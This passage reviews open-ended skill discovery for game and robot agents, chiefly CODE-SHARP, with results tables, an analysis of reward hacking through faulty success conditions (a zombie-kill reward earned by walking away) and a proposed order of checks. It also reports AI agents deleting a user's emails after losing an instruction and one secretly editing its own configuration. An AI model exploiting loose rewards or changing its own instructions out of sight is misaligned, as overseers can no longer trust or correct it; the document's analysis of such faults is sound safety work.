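In the long training run on the larger Craftax, about 20 skills had revised versions by the end, including the one for killing an orc warrior. The final agent succeeded 41.0% of the time with the revised versions and 24.3% with the originals. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the revisions slightly, because the agent kept training with them and not with the originals.

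### Training one agent on everything

A single goal-conditioned policy trains on the whole archive. When the active skill succeeds, the agent earns

reward = min(1/(ρ + ε), 10)

Here ρ is the success rate on that skill, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. All other steps give zero reward.

| Success rate | Reward for a success | Average reward per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
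| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 |

Skills with a success rate above 10% each earn an average of about one point per attempt, so easy skills don't outweigh hard ones. Below 10%, the reward for each success is capped. Without the cap, one lucky success at a skill that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would earn 1,000 points and could destabilize training.

When the agent completes its target, the game continues and the program picks a new target for it to pursue from its current position. Bornemann and colleagues call this open-ended training. They choose targets by opportunistic sampling, which favours skills whose requirements are rarely met but are met now. For example, if an agent has a stone pickaxe and has just reached some iron, mining it gets more weight than finding a tree, which the agent could practise almost anywhere.

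### Results on Craftax-Classic and XLand-MiniGrid

Bornemann and colleagues ran CODE-SHARP, OMNI and ELLM on Craftax-Classic. CODE-SHARP had 25 rounds of discovery and 100 million steps of play. Its median success rate across the game's achievements was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM. Only CODE-SHARP's agents made iron tools or mined diamonds.

The medians make the gap look larger than it is. A median jumps once an agent masters more than half of the achievements, and it doesn't reflect how the agent does on the rest. In a repeat with a smaller language model, CODE-SHARP's median was 96.3% but its mean was 73.3%. The means for OMNI and ELLM were 39.2% and 39.8%, so CODE-SHARP's mean was a little under twice theirs. That is still a large lead, especially since the other two methods used a bigger language model.

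A mean that far below the median also implies that the agent seldom or never completed some achievements. ELLM did better than CODE-SHARP on some individual achievements. One likely reason is that CODE-SHARP's agent practises only what the archive contains, so an achievement without a working skill gets no reward.

Matthews and colleagues' agents reached about 90% of the maximum score on the game's own rewards, but they trained for ten times as many steps.

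On XLand-MiniGrid, with 40 rounds and the same number of steps, CODE-SHARP's median was 2.7 times that of the earlier methods. The lead is smaller, but the result is also useful because XLand-MiniGrid's goals are arbitrary combinations of coloured shapes. Minecraft guides would not help a language model with these goals, although the model could read the source code.

### The long run on the larger Craftax

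The longest experiment used the full nine-floor Craftax, with 100 rounds of discovery and two billion steps. Three runs produced about 90 skills each. To find out what the agents could do, Bornemann and colleagues wrote four long tasks, each a sequence of milestones:

- *Crafting* has five milestones, from a wooden pickaxe to iron armour.
- *Dungeon* has 11, which involve collecting supplies, going down one floor, finding a potion, killing a monster, coming back up and eating.
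- *Mines* has ten and ends with finding a diamond two floors down.
- *Navigation* has six and ends with finding an enchantment table three floors down.

CODE-SHARP's agents did not train on these tasks. A language model read the milestones, the source code and the archive, and wrote a program in the same format as a skill, with each milestone as a requirement. The agents then followed that program.

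The score for a task is a geometric mean of the success rates on its milestones. Several agents never reached the later milestones, and an ordinary geometric mean would give them zero. The published figures fit a version that adds 1 to each percentage first and subtracts 1 at the end:

score = [(p₁ + 1)(p₂ + 1)…(pₙ + 1)]^(1/n) − 1

Agents trained only on the Crafting task, for example, made a wooden pickaxe 99.0% of the time and a stone one 97.7% of the time, but never made an iron one. With zeros for the other three milestones, they scored 5.3.

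The table compares CODE-SHARP with an agent trained on the game's own hand-written rewards, before and after fine-tuning on the tasks.

| Task | CODE-SHARP | Game's own rewards | Game's own rewards, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 66.5 | 35.2 | about 58 |
| Dungeon | 87.4 | 24.4 | 77.1 |
| Mines | 35.6 | 20.0 | 39.2 |
| Navigation | 12.7 | 6.9 | 17.3 |
| Average | 50.5 | 21.6 | 47.9 |

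The fine-tuned agents and CODE-SHARP's agents performed about equally well on average. CODE-SHARP's agents were clearly better on Dungeon and clearly worse on Navigation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped on Mines. Both rarely reached the hardest milestones. CODE-SHARP's agents found a diamond in 1.3% of attempts and an enchantment table in 0.1%, compared with 1.2% and 1.6% for the fine-tuned agents.

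Matching the fine-tuned agents is a good result for CODE-SHARP, because those agents had both the game's hand-written rewards and practice on the tasks. Agents trained from scratch on the milestones alone averaged about 12, so a person can't get the same result just by rewarding the milestones.

#### How the claims changed

The fine-tuned agent appeared only in a later version of the paper. In February, the strongest baseline was the same kind of agent without fine-tuning, and Bornemann and colleagues reported that CODE-SHARP beat the baselines by more than 134% on average (50.5 versus 21.6).

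The February comparison was unfair to the baseline agent, which had no way to know the task. On Dungeon, it had to collect a sapling by chance before going downstairs, and it did both in that order in only 11% of attempts. After fine-tuning, it did so in 80%. CODE-SHARP leads the better baseline by about 6%, and according to the current abstract, its agents match those trained on ground-truth rewards.

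The February version also reported that only CODE-SHARP's agents ever found diamonds or the enchantment table. That is no longer true either, since the fine-tuned agents found both. But the February version tested only the larger Craftax, and the later comparisons with OMNI and ELLM are stronger evidence for the method than the original 134% figure.

#### Programs without a hierarchy

Another later addition is CODE-FRP, a version that uses flat reward programs. Each program contains the whole sequence of steps and can't call earlier skills. The program for an iron pickaxe, for example, has to cover the work of 11 earlier skills.

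The flat version, CODE-FRP, scored 31.0 on Dungeon, 6.7 on Mines and 2.3 on Navigation, compared with CODE-SHARP's 87.4, 35.6 and 12.7. The gap widens as the sequence gets longer. On Dungeon, CODE-FRP's agents made a wooden pickaxe in 94% of attempts, but made torches in 69%, reached the dungeon in 24% and finished in 4%. CODE-SHARP's agents finished in 68%. This is probably the best evidence that the gains come partly from the hierarchy, and not just from having a language model write rewards.

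#### Which parts of the training matter

Bornemann and colleagues also tested versions of the training procedure with parts removed. Every version trained on the same finished archive, with skills added in the order they were discovered, so the differences in results come from the training procedure alone.

| Training procedure | Average score on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 50.5 |
| Targets drawn evenly from the archive | 31.9 |
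| The same, with no scaling of rewards by success rate | 21.2 |
| The same, with the game restarting after each target | 13.5 |

Choosing targets opportunistically made the largest difference, at 18.6 points. But the researchers removed the parts one after another, so the size of each drop may depend on the order. For instance, opportunistic sampling might help less without scaled rewards. The overall fall from 50.5 to 13.5 is more reliable, and it shows that an agent with a good archive still performs poorly under a plain training procedure.

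#### What the 90 skills are

One published archive shows the order in which skills were added. The first skills cover finding trees, water and cows. Next come wood and stone tools, followed by torches, iron tools and the way down to the dungeon. The last skill is reaching the fourth floor. The skills' average complexity rose throughout, and scores on the tasks were still rising when the experiment stopped. Bornemann and colleagues attribute the stop to limited computing power.

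The skills are somewhat less varied than their number suggests. More than 20 involve finding, approaching, facing, standing on or using a ladder on different floors. Two skills for collecting saplings have the same success condition and differ only in where the agent starts. These small steps may help the agent, but they are closer to "collect two wood" than to a new ability.

The programs that combine the skills can be faulty too. One published example for the Crafting task starts by requiring a crafting table within two squares. When the agent leaves to look for stone, that requirement fails and the program sends it to place another table. Results on this task varied widely, with the lowest success rates at 46% for a wooden pickaxe and 2% for a stone one. This mistake would produce roughly those rates, but the link is a guess.

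### The help it had

Bornemann and colleagues describe CODE-SHARP as training agents fully autonomously. Nobody wrote a reward for any particular skill, but people still contributed a good deal.

The most important input was the environment's source code, which gave the language model the crafting recipes, the names of all the objects and how to test for them. The researchers also tested the method without source code, in Craftax-Classic and in the simulated kitchen AI2-THOR. People also supplied skill categories such as "crafting" and "fighting", which already contain some information about what is worth learning.

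The prompts contain further hints. The coding prompt gives the correct success condition for a wooden pickaxe, and the proposal prompt includes a rule that mining two pieces of wood is not a new skill once the agent can mine one. Most of the other rules are general, but they seem to have been written in response to mistakes the language model made, and a new environment might need new rules.

In the long Craftax run, the researchers also kept the player's health from falling below a minimum. Staying alive is a large part of Craftax's difficulty, so the run's scores are hard to compare with results on the unmodified game. The Craftax-Classic runs used the ordinary survival rules.

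### Planning back from a goal

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses many of the same ideas but starts from a goal the user supplies, such as collecting a diamond. A language model reads the game's manual and describes the skills that might be needed. Each description states what must be true beforehand, what the skill achieves and what it uses up.

A classical planning algorithm, STRIPS, then finds a sequence of skills that leads to the goal. The method trains the first skill in the sequence that the agent hasn't learned, running the earlier ones to reach that skill's starting point. It moves on once the skill succeeds 30% of the time, and trains the final goal until its success rate reaches 99% or training ends.

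This approach falls between reward design for a given task and open-ended discovery. It generates the intermediate skills and their rewards, but which skills are worth learning depends on the goal.

The language model's descriptions are often wrong, and SCALAR corrects them from experience. After the first few successes at a skill, the model revises the description using a record of what the agent had at the start, along the way and at the end. Its first estimate for a diamond was 19 pieces of wood, 11 stone and three iron, which it revised to nine, five and one. It uses the whole record because an agent that starts with too little iron may pick up more on the way, so the starting inventory alone would make the requirement look lower than it is.

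On Craftax-Classic, SCALAR's agents collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes after a billion steps, compared with 46.9% for the best standard algorithm. Without the corrections, SCALAR's success rate fell to 67.3% for collecting a diamond and from 90.7% to zero for eating a plant. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the manual omits that the agent has to keep itself fed and rested in the meantime.

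Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes. When an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one, uncorrected agents got a diamond 5.4% of the time, while corrected agents got one 86.1% of the time.

CODE-SHARP doesn't record what a skill uses up. If the wood runs out, its rule sends the agent back for more, which takes extra time but needs no arithmetic. SCALAR works out the quantities in advance and follows a fixed order, so its agent can't take advantage of coal it passes while looking for wood. People must also define the vocabulary for SCALAR's conditions beforehand, while CODE-SHARP's programs can test anything in the game's state.

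Both methods must get the agent to practise skills that come late in a long sequence. SCALAR saves the game where the newest skill begins and often restarts from there. In the larger Craftax, this raised success at reaching the third floor from 1.3% to 9.1%. When the agent restarted from a saved game 99.9% of the time, it overfitted to the map, and its success rate was 12 to 18 points lower on new maps. Opportunistic sampling provides some of the same benefit without saved games, but the agent has to wait for a chance to practise the skill.

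A supplied goal keeps training focused but can leave out useful skills. SCALAR's agents reached the dungeon in 58.4% of episodes, while agents trained with the standard algorithms reached it in between 77% and 97%. No skill in SCALAR's plan taught fighting because an agent can reach the dungeon without it, but an agent that can fight is more likely to survive. This is a practical reason to learn skills without a goal in mind, since some of them help with tasks that don't appear to need them.

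#### The diamond comparison

The latest version of the CODE-SHARP paper compares the method with SCALAR. Bornemann and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps of goal-free discovery on Craftax-Classic, then for another 200 million on only the diamond skill and its prerequisites. These agents mined a diamond 63.2% of the time, compared with 45% for SCALAR after a billion steps.

The 45% comes from the version of SCALAR that uses a Transformer-XL, a network with a memory of past observations. That figure was chosen because CODE-SHARP uses the same kind of network. But SCALAR reaches 88.2% with a simpler network that has no memory, which would be the better choice for a user who wanted diamonds.

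The lower figure is also a little doubtful. Zabounidis and colleagues give it in their main table, but in an appendix they describe the two networks as performing similarly on diamonds. The Transformer-XL version never ate a plant, and they have no explanation for that.

The two methods also worked from different information. CODE-SHARP's language model read the game's source code, while SCALAR's read a manual. Nobody has run both under the same conditions. CODE-SHARP's agents reached 63.2% with less than a third of the steps, so the skills they had learned without a goal were evidently a useful start. It is not known whether the agents would match SCALAR's 88.2% after a billion steps.

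## Checking rewards for skills nobody specified

The diamond comparison works because Craftax records whether the player has a diamond, independently of each method's own code. Most discovered skills have no such outside record. In CODE-SHARP, a skill's success condition rewards the agent during training and is also used to calculate the skill's success rate. That rate then determines whether the skill enters the archive, how large its reward is and which revised version is kept. If the condition is wrong, all of these decisions are based on a wrong success rate.

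The archive that Bornemann and colleagues published from one of their long Craftax runs seems to contain a reward that doesn't match its skill. PlaceTorch should teach the agent to put down a torch, but its condition is only that there is a torch in the area. Dungeon rooms already have torches in their corners, so an agent that enters one carrying a torch would be credited with placing one. Another skill, for entering a room from a corridor, has exactly the same condition. The published list gives conditions in shorthand, so the real code may be stricter.

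### Why a learnability test misses this

Attempts that pass a faulty condition are of two kinds, so

measured success rate = share that pass by doing the skill + share that pass some other way

The learnability test measures only the total. Trial training strengthens any behaviour that passes the condition, so an agent that finds a trick by chance will use it more often, which raises the total. Once the total has risen by 0.05, the skill enters the archive, even if the agent has not improved at the skill itself.

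The test is also more likely to accept a condition that the agent can satisfy with an easy trick. For a hard skill, it may reject a correct condition because a few short training periods produce no improvement, and accept one that is too loose because they produce a large improvement.

Suppose 10 of every 100 candidates have an exploitable condition, and 95% of these pass the test, compared with 80% of the sound ones. The archive gains 9.5 exploitable skills and 72 sound ones, so the exploitable share rises from 10% to almost 12%. These figures are invented, but the share rises whenever exploitable skills are easier to learn than sound ones.

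The test catches conditions that are never true or always true, because their success rate can't rise. It misses conditions that the agent can learn to satisfy in the wrong way.

### Whether revising skills adds to the risk

CODE-SHARP keeps the variant of a skill that succeeds most often, but its prompts forbid changing the success condition. The prompt for proposing variants allows such changes "under no circumstances", and the prompt for coding them requires the condition to match the original exactly. The later version of the prompts also removes reward values from the numbers a variant may adjust.

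These are only instructions to a language model, though, and the coding prompt also includes an instruction to correct minor logical errors in the condition. The published algorithm has no step that compares the new condition with the old one. A developer could fix this by scoring every variant with the original skill's code.

Even a fixed condition leaves some risk, because a variant can change the agent's route. The model might propose a variant of PlaceTorch that first sends the agent down to the dungeon. The agent would pass more often there, so the archive would keep a variant that leads straight to the loophole. The reported gain in success for revised skills is also measured with the skills' own conditions, so it could reflect better routes or better use of loopholes, although the improvement in the orc warrior skill is clearly real.

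Keeping the condition fixed also means that revision can never repair a bad one. The method mostly revises skills with low success rates, so it will seldom return to a skill that the agent passes easily by a trick.

### The audit of CODE-SHARP's judge

Bornemann and colleagues audited the judge, the language model that selects candidates before the learnability test. They looked for duplicates, success conditions that did not match the intended skill, and candidates the agent then failed to learn.

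In the simulated kitchen AI2-THOR, 4.6% were exact duplicates. In Craftax-Classic, 9.6% had a misspecified condition. The learnability test rejected 7.1% to 18.9%, depending on the environment.

The rejection figure is the least worrying of these, because the test is meant to catch such candidates. Some may have been sound skills that needed more training. The misspecified conditions matter more, because the test may well accept them. At a rate of 9.6%, an archive of 90 skills would contain eight or nine with misspecified conditions.

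Counting only exact duplicates overstates the variety of skills. In the published archive from the larger Craftax, about 25 of the 93 skills share their success condition with at least one other skill. For example, three skills succeed when the agent is near water in the mines. The judge's prompt gives "DrinkWaterSafe" as an example of a skill that is not new if "DrinkWater" exists, yet the archive has both DrinkWaterLevel2 and DrinkWaterLevel2Improved.

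Two skills can share a condition without harm if they differ only in how the agent meets it. Sharing is more serious when the skills' names describe different achievements. For example, MineStalagmiteLevel2 has the same condition as MineStone, so any piece of stone would satisfy it.

#### The monster that vanished

The main error the audit found was in the reward for killing monsters. The generated code compared the game's state before and after a step and counted a kill if a monster had disappeared. But the game also removes monsters that are out of the player's view, so an agent could earn the reward by walking away.

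Comparing the generated condition with the true one on the same attempts reveals the fault. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 100 attempts at killing a zombie before trial training and 100 after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent killed the zombie | 8 | 5 |
| Zombie vanished out of view | 12 | 55 |
| Neither | 80 | 40 |
| Success by the generated condition | 20% | 60% |
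| Success by the true condition | 8% | 5% |

The learnability test would accept the skill because the pass rate rose by 40 percentage points, even though the agent had become slightly worse at killing zombies. Of the 60 attempts that passed after training, 55 were false passes.

The comparison can miss a faulty reward if the wrong attempts are recorded. The two conditions give different results only when a zombie disappears without dying, so recording only a skilled player who killed every zombie would not have revealed the fault. The recordings have to include agents that run away, preferably the agent that trained on the faulty reward.

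The larger game probably allowed a better condition, because it counts the monsters killed on each floor. The archive's skill for killing eight monsters uses that count. A zombie skill could require the count to go up in the same step as the zombie disappears. This could still give a false reward if the agent killed something else in that step, but it would be much harder to exploit.

CODE-SHARP's agents scored only 0.135 out of 1 for defeating zombies. A reward for making zombies vanish would produce a low score like this, but this explanation is an inference. Another possible cause appears in the published archive, which comes from the larger game. The zombie skill there doesn't require a sword, and it sends the agent to look for stone when no zombie is nearby.

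### What can stand in for fitness

#### A model as judge

A language model can read every condition in a large archive, which few people would have time to do. It can catch missing prerequisites, wrong thresholds and obvious repeats. But CODE-SHARP's judge sees only the code and the recorded success rates, not the agent's behavior, which makes it hard to spot a mistake about how monsters leave the game.

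In the long Craftax runs, Qwen3 proposed the skills, coded them and judged them. If it got a rule of the game wrong when writing a condition, it could easily make the same mistake when checking that condition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang et al.) describes this problem for language models trained on AI feedback, where the reward has the same blind spots as the model that supplies it.

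They also warn that an evaluator and the policy it trains can adapt to each other until the blind spots become stable. CODE-SHARP has a milder form of this problem, because training changes the agent but not the judge. But the judge is shown the existing archive and can treat earlier mistakes in it as precedents. Its prompt includes a rule against repeating a mistake just because an accepted skill already contains it, presumably because this had happened.

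A judge that watches the agent would help with some of these faults, but it brings errors of its own, as LMA3's did.

#### Achievements that people defined

Craftax's achievements are a much firmer check because Matthews and colleagues wrote them before CODE-SHARP existed. For the long runs, Bornemann and colleagues removed all mention of rewards and achievements from the source code that the language model read, so it couldn't copy them. They also tested the AI2-THOR agents on achievements defined independently of the discovered skills.

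A high score on a list of skills written by a game's designers shows that the agent can do the things on the list, while a low score can expose a skill that succeeds only by its own standard. But the score doesn't measure skills missing from the list, which are the reason for using open-ended discovery. If an agent learned something valuable that the designers had never considered, its score would not change.

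#### New tasks built from old skills

The February version of the CODE-SHARP paper relied on a third kind of evidence, agents' results on the four long tasks when they followed programs built from discovered skills. Bornemann and colleagues concluded from these results that the skills' rewards match the skills' stated goals.

This is good evidence for the skills that the programs needed. The researchers defined the milestones, and an agent that earned its reward without actually making a stone pickaxe would not get far in the mines. But the four published programs directly call only 7 to 11 skills each, from archives of about 90. Each call also uses the skill's prerequisites, but no task tests many of the remaining skills. The planning prompt also includes an instruction to prefer skills with high success rates, so skills that the agent rarely completes are less likely to be tested.

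Results on long tasks are also hard to trace to a single skill. A skill with a faulty condition may still help if it leaves the agent in a useful place, and an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to a faulty reward. For example, the archive had no skill for finding an enchantment table, so the Navigation program used one for entering rooms two floors higher up. The agents almost never found the table, but this reflects the missing skill more than the rewards of the other skills.

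Achievements and composed tasks are the stronger evidence that an agent has learned a real skill. When neither covers a skill, someone still has to look at what the agent does.

### Which skills an agent should learn at all

A skill can pass all these checks even if nobody wants the agent to have it, because novelty and learnability don't measure harm. For an agent with access to somebody's mailbox, deleting every message would be new and easy to learn, and a correct success condition would be simple to write.

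*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended systems need their own safety agenda. It distinguishes the experimenter's *ideal objective*, the *explicit incentives* that drive the search, and the *agent incentives* that a learning agent ends up pursuing. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive usually translates the objective directly, such as rewarding a classifier for accuracy. In open-ended search, it is a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something worthwhile, so the results are harder to control.

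Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction and produced human intelligence along the way. Humans then developed aims of their own and invented birth control. Much AI safety research tries to prevent this kind of divergence from the original objective. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that love, justice and creativity owe a lot to it, so some divergence may be desirable.

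This argument is interesting, but it gives little reason to hope that a new system will turn out well. Evolution is a single case, and the people judging its outcome are products of evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues call for research instead of relying on such hopes. They want to know whether open-ended processes have regularities that people could predict and use, for instance whether evolution would produce similar results if it ran again.

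Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, focus on why a single safety check doesn't last. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact A, which here could be a skill, as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it causes and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. An artifact is acceptable if its risk is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if one artifact meets the threshold and a later one exceeds it. Finding the first 50 skills in an archive harmless therefore gives no guarantee about the 51st.

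The formula defines failure but doesn't show that it is likely, since a skill can be hard to predict and still be safe. As written, the formula also uses estimates of both risks made at time t, so the observer could already recognise the later artifact as dangerous. The more worrying case is a skill that looks safe in advance but turns out to be dangerous.

Sheth and colleagues take their practical examples from AI agents that act on people's computers. One agent had access to a user's inbox and was told to ask before acting. It lost that instruction when the system compressed its memory, and it began deleting emails. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues present these as early signs. Both are real failures of control over long periods, but neither agent was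 running open-ended skill discovery.

CODE-SHARP also fits their description only partly. They say that open-ended systems lack a fixed, explicit objective, which is true of CODE-SHARP's archive as a whole. But each skill has an explicit condition that a person can read, and the archive records which other skills depend on it. Someone who reads the code can therefore trace the system's behaviour more easily than that of an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

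The case for open-endedness starts from the limits of fixed objectives. Ecoffet and colleagues note that for many years researchers could not tell whether deep neural networks had much potential, so a search that followed only promising directions might have dropped them. Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for AI that surpasses people. They acknowledge that the risks are substantial, but argue that the solutions may depend on how the system works, so researchers should develop safety and open-endedness together. They treat solving the safety problems as part of the minimum specification, and think nobody should try to build a powerful system that still has them.

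The two positions mostly differ on timing. If "safety first" means solving the problems before deployment, both sides could support experiments in a closed simulation. Sheth and colleagues also write that the risks need attention before further development, which is a stronger demand. Researchers probably could not meet it completely, since they learned about errors like the vanishing monster by building a system and auditing it.

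In the impact statement of the February paper, Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that systems which acquire abilities autonomously may raise control and safety problems as they scale. They see no need to discuss specific social impacts because their work is an early step and stays in simulation. That is reasonable for Craftax, where a badly chosen skill harms only simulated creatures. But they also say the method can't yet be applied to robotics, and they propose research to extend it beyond environments written in code, where harm would no longer be confined to a simulation.

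### An order for the checks

Most of these checks should run in order of the resources they need, from least to most. But limits on what the agent can affect have to come first, because training outside a simulation can itself do damage.

1. Restrict what the agent can reach, and write down outcomes that no skill may aim for. A filter on undesirable states, like the one in FoG, can help with harms that somebody has thought to describe.

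2. Compare each new success condition with those already in the archive. If two skills have different names and the same condition, read both. This takes no training and would have flagged PlaceTorch.

3. Have a person or a different model write the condition again from the skill's description, without seeing the first version. Run both on the same recordings and inspect every disagreement. Include agents that stand still, walk away, or start next to the object they should create. One of CODE-SHARP's own task programs contains a better test for placing a torch, which checks that the player has fewer torches than a step earlier. An agent can't pass that by walking into a lit room.

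4. Run the learnability test and keep the recordings. Treat a pass as evidence that the agent can satisfy the condition, and nothing more.

5. Have a person watch a random sample of the attempts that passed after training. If 10% of all passes were false, the chance of seeing none in 30 clips would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. For 90 skills, this means watching 2,700 clips, so start with the skills that many others call. If the condition is sound but the behaviour looks odd, continue with the diagnostics for known tasks.

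6. Test the agent on tasks and achievements that played no part in discovery. If it does badly, check whether the archive lacks a skill before blaming a reward.

7. Watch a new sample whenever a revision changes a skill's route or the agent has trained for much longer. If a condition turns out to be faulty, correct it, retrain the skill, and then retest every skill that calls it.

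## Rewarding skills when source code or exact state is missing

Most of these checks need a success condition that runs as code and reads information about the environment. In Craftax, the code can read the whole state, and the language model that writes the condition usually has the source code as well. A commercial video game or a robot's camera provides much less information.

Without the source code, the model can still write a success condition that a program can check, but it has to guess the environment's rules for meeting it. If the state is missing, the program has nothing to check the condition against, so something else has to judge success.

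### State without source code

Bornemann and colleagues repeated their Craftax-Classic experiment without giving the language model the source code. The model still received information about the game's state and the things in it, but not the recipes. The mean success rate over the 22 achievements fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, while the median rose slightly, from 96.3% to 96.8%.

The agents learned fewer skills than before, but they performed most of them as well as before. The model never defined working skills for making iron tools or mining diamonds, because it used Minecraft's recipes. In Minecraft, an iron pickaxe takes three smelted ingots and two sticks. Craftax has no ingots or sticks, and the player makes the pickaxe from wood, coal and iron beside a table and a furnace.

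These missing skills could explain most of the drop. In the main experiment, which used a larger language model, agents made iron swords in 94.9% of episodes and iron pickaxes in 94.7%, and mined diamonds in 16.0%. Setting all three rates to zero would lower the mean by about nine points, close to the 11-point drop with the smaller model.

Some wrong guesses do little harm. If a program asks for three pieces of iron when one is enough, the agent wastes time but still gets its pickaxe. But if the program leaves out coal, the agent may reach the table with no way to succeed, and so have no reward to learn from. SCALAR's corrections from experience would help with the first kind of mistake, but they need a few successes to start from.

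Without source code, CODE-SHARP still had a much higher mean than OMNI, which had the code and a larger language model. Many of Minecraft's rules carry over to Craftax, though, so lacking the code could hurt performance more in a less familiar game.

### A kitchen known only from its starting state

The source code of AI2-THOR, the simulated kitchen, is too long for the language model's input, so Bornemann and colleagues gave the model only the initial state. They ran CODE-SHARP three times, each for 100 rounds of discovery and 2.5 million steps.

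To score the agents, the researchers wrote 98 achievements before discovery began, from picking up an object to frying a sliced potato. Each one tests the simulator's record of an object and counts only if its condition becomes true during the episode. An achievement's depth is the smallest number of interactions it needs, not counting walking.

CODE-SHARP's median success rate was 66.7%, while ELLM and OMNI both had medians of 0%. As in Craftax, the medians exaggerate the gap. The means were 56.1% for CODE-SHARP, 22.0% for ELLM and 20.1% for OMNI. Success also fell steeply with depth, as the table shows. CODE-FRP is again the version with flat programs.

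| Depth | Achievements | CODE-SHARP | CODE-FRP | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 90.3% | 89.3% | 61.1% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 37 | 48.5% | 31.4% | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 23 | 34.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 to 6 | 6 | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The paper gives CODE-SHARP 6.9% at depth four and above, which is the average of the three depths rather than of the six achievements.)

At depth 1, flat programs did as well as hierarchical ones, so the hierarchy helps only once a skill has earlier steps to reuse. The results for the deepest achievements are based on very little data. CODE-SHARP's agents fried a sliced potato in 16.7% of episodes, which is eight of 48 episodes across three runs. They never completed any of the three achievements at depth 5.

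The median may also reflect differences between runs more than unreliable agents. An achievement that works every time in two runs and never in the third scores 66.7%.

The audit of CODE-SHARP's judge found no misspecified success conditions in the AI2-THOR kitchen, compared with 9.6% in Craftax-Classic, where the model had the full source code. AI2-THOR labels its objects with properties such as whether they are sliced, so a condition often only has to check a label. Clearly labelled state may therefore matter more than source code for getting the condition right, while source code may help more with finding a route to the goal.

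For each skill in the audit, the researchers ran a fixed policy for at least 150 episodes and compared its success rate under the generated condition with its rate under a correct one. This comparison would miss errors that cancel each other out, as well as any loophole the policy had not yet found.

### Checking a robot's coded tests with a vision-language model

Success conditions for robot skills are harder to write, even in a simulation that supplies every object's position. In *Agentic Skill Discovery*, Zhao, Weber and Wermter (2024) tried an early remedy on a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes, a plate and a drawer. GPT-3.5 proposed tasks one at a time, considering which earlier ones had succeeded or failed. It wrote several success conditions for each task and several reward functions for each condition, and a search like Eureka's improved the reward functions over three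 rounds.

If a trained policy passed its coded condition, GPT-4V, a vision-language model, checked the policy again. GPT-4V saw only the first and last images of an attempt, with a description of the state at each, and answered "success" or "fail".

The second check was necessary because the same language model wrote both the reward and the test, so it was checking its own work. In one of its conditions for picking up a cube, a comment described the gripper closing around the cube, but the code checked only that the gripper was closed, so the arm could meet the condition with nothing in its gripper.

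Zhao and colleagues then inspected the policies by hand, so their published counts show how often each check was wrong. The totals below leave out closing the drawer because the drawer was already closed when the task began.

| Tasks | Passed the coded condition | Of these, correct | Also approved by GPT-4V | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position (7 tasks) | 98 | 95 | 81 | 80 |
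| All others, such as picking up or sliding (14 tasks) | 122 | 22 | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 220 | 117 | 111 | 102 |

Overall, 53% of the policies that passed a coded condition had learned the task, compared with 92% of those that GPT-4V also approved. But most of the correct policies came from the easy tasks. On the other tasks, the coded conditions were wrong far more often than right, and about a quarter of the policies that GPT-4V approved had not learned the task.

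The robot did worse at stacking one cube on the other. In a separate set of results, 55 policies passed the coded condition and GPT-4V approved four, but none of the 55 had stacked the cubes. The robot stacked them only after the language model split the task into picking up the cube and then placing it.

GPT-4V is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But it would still have only two images, which don't show what happened in between. For example, one proposed task was to move the gripper above a cube without touching it. The coded conditions could not test for touching either, because the environment had no collision detection.

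GPT-4V also checked only the policies that had passed. This saved money, but the loop had no way to detect a condition that was too strict.

### Scoring the picture on the screen

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that improves itself without coded conditions. The agent, from Google DeepMind, plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is a small version of Gemini, Google's foundation model, trained further on recordings of people playing.

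Gemini also proposes a task that the agent can probably do from its current position. It then scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success, and the agent trains on its own scored attempts. RDA also scores videos, but a person gives it the task.

The judge follows a written rubric, which the team adjusted until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos in a small dataset. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions, and a single score combines both.

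The team tested the judge in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. To separate the effect of the judge's scores from the choice of tasks, they used a fixed list that included gathering berries, putting out a campfire and walking to a rain collector. The agent's scores rose steadily over rounds of training and eventually passed 50 across the whole list. On some tasks, the agent outscored recorded human attempts.

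This shows that an agent can learn from a judge that has no access to the game's internal state. But Gemini's rubric supplied both the reward and the scores, so any mistake it overlooked would raise both. A higher score than a person's may also partly reflect fewer wasted movements. Coded tests, which the paper uses elsewhere to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, would be stronger evidence that SIMA 2 had learned the tasks.

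Gemini can apparently score attempts at games that it can hardly play. Without training on gameplay, the small version completed 3.2% of tasks in the team's training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. This kind of self-improvement would probably not work if scoring an attempt were as hard as making one.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that SIMA 2 also improved itself in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a description. These worlds have no inventory or object list that reward code could check, so the obvious way to reward a skill there is to use a judge that evaluates the screen images. The judge can still miss anything the images don't show, as people did when they rated robots that had to touch a patient in the right place.

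### Language-model agents whose answers code can check

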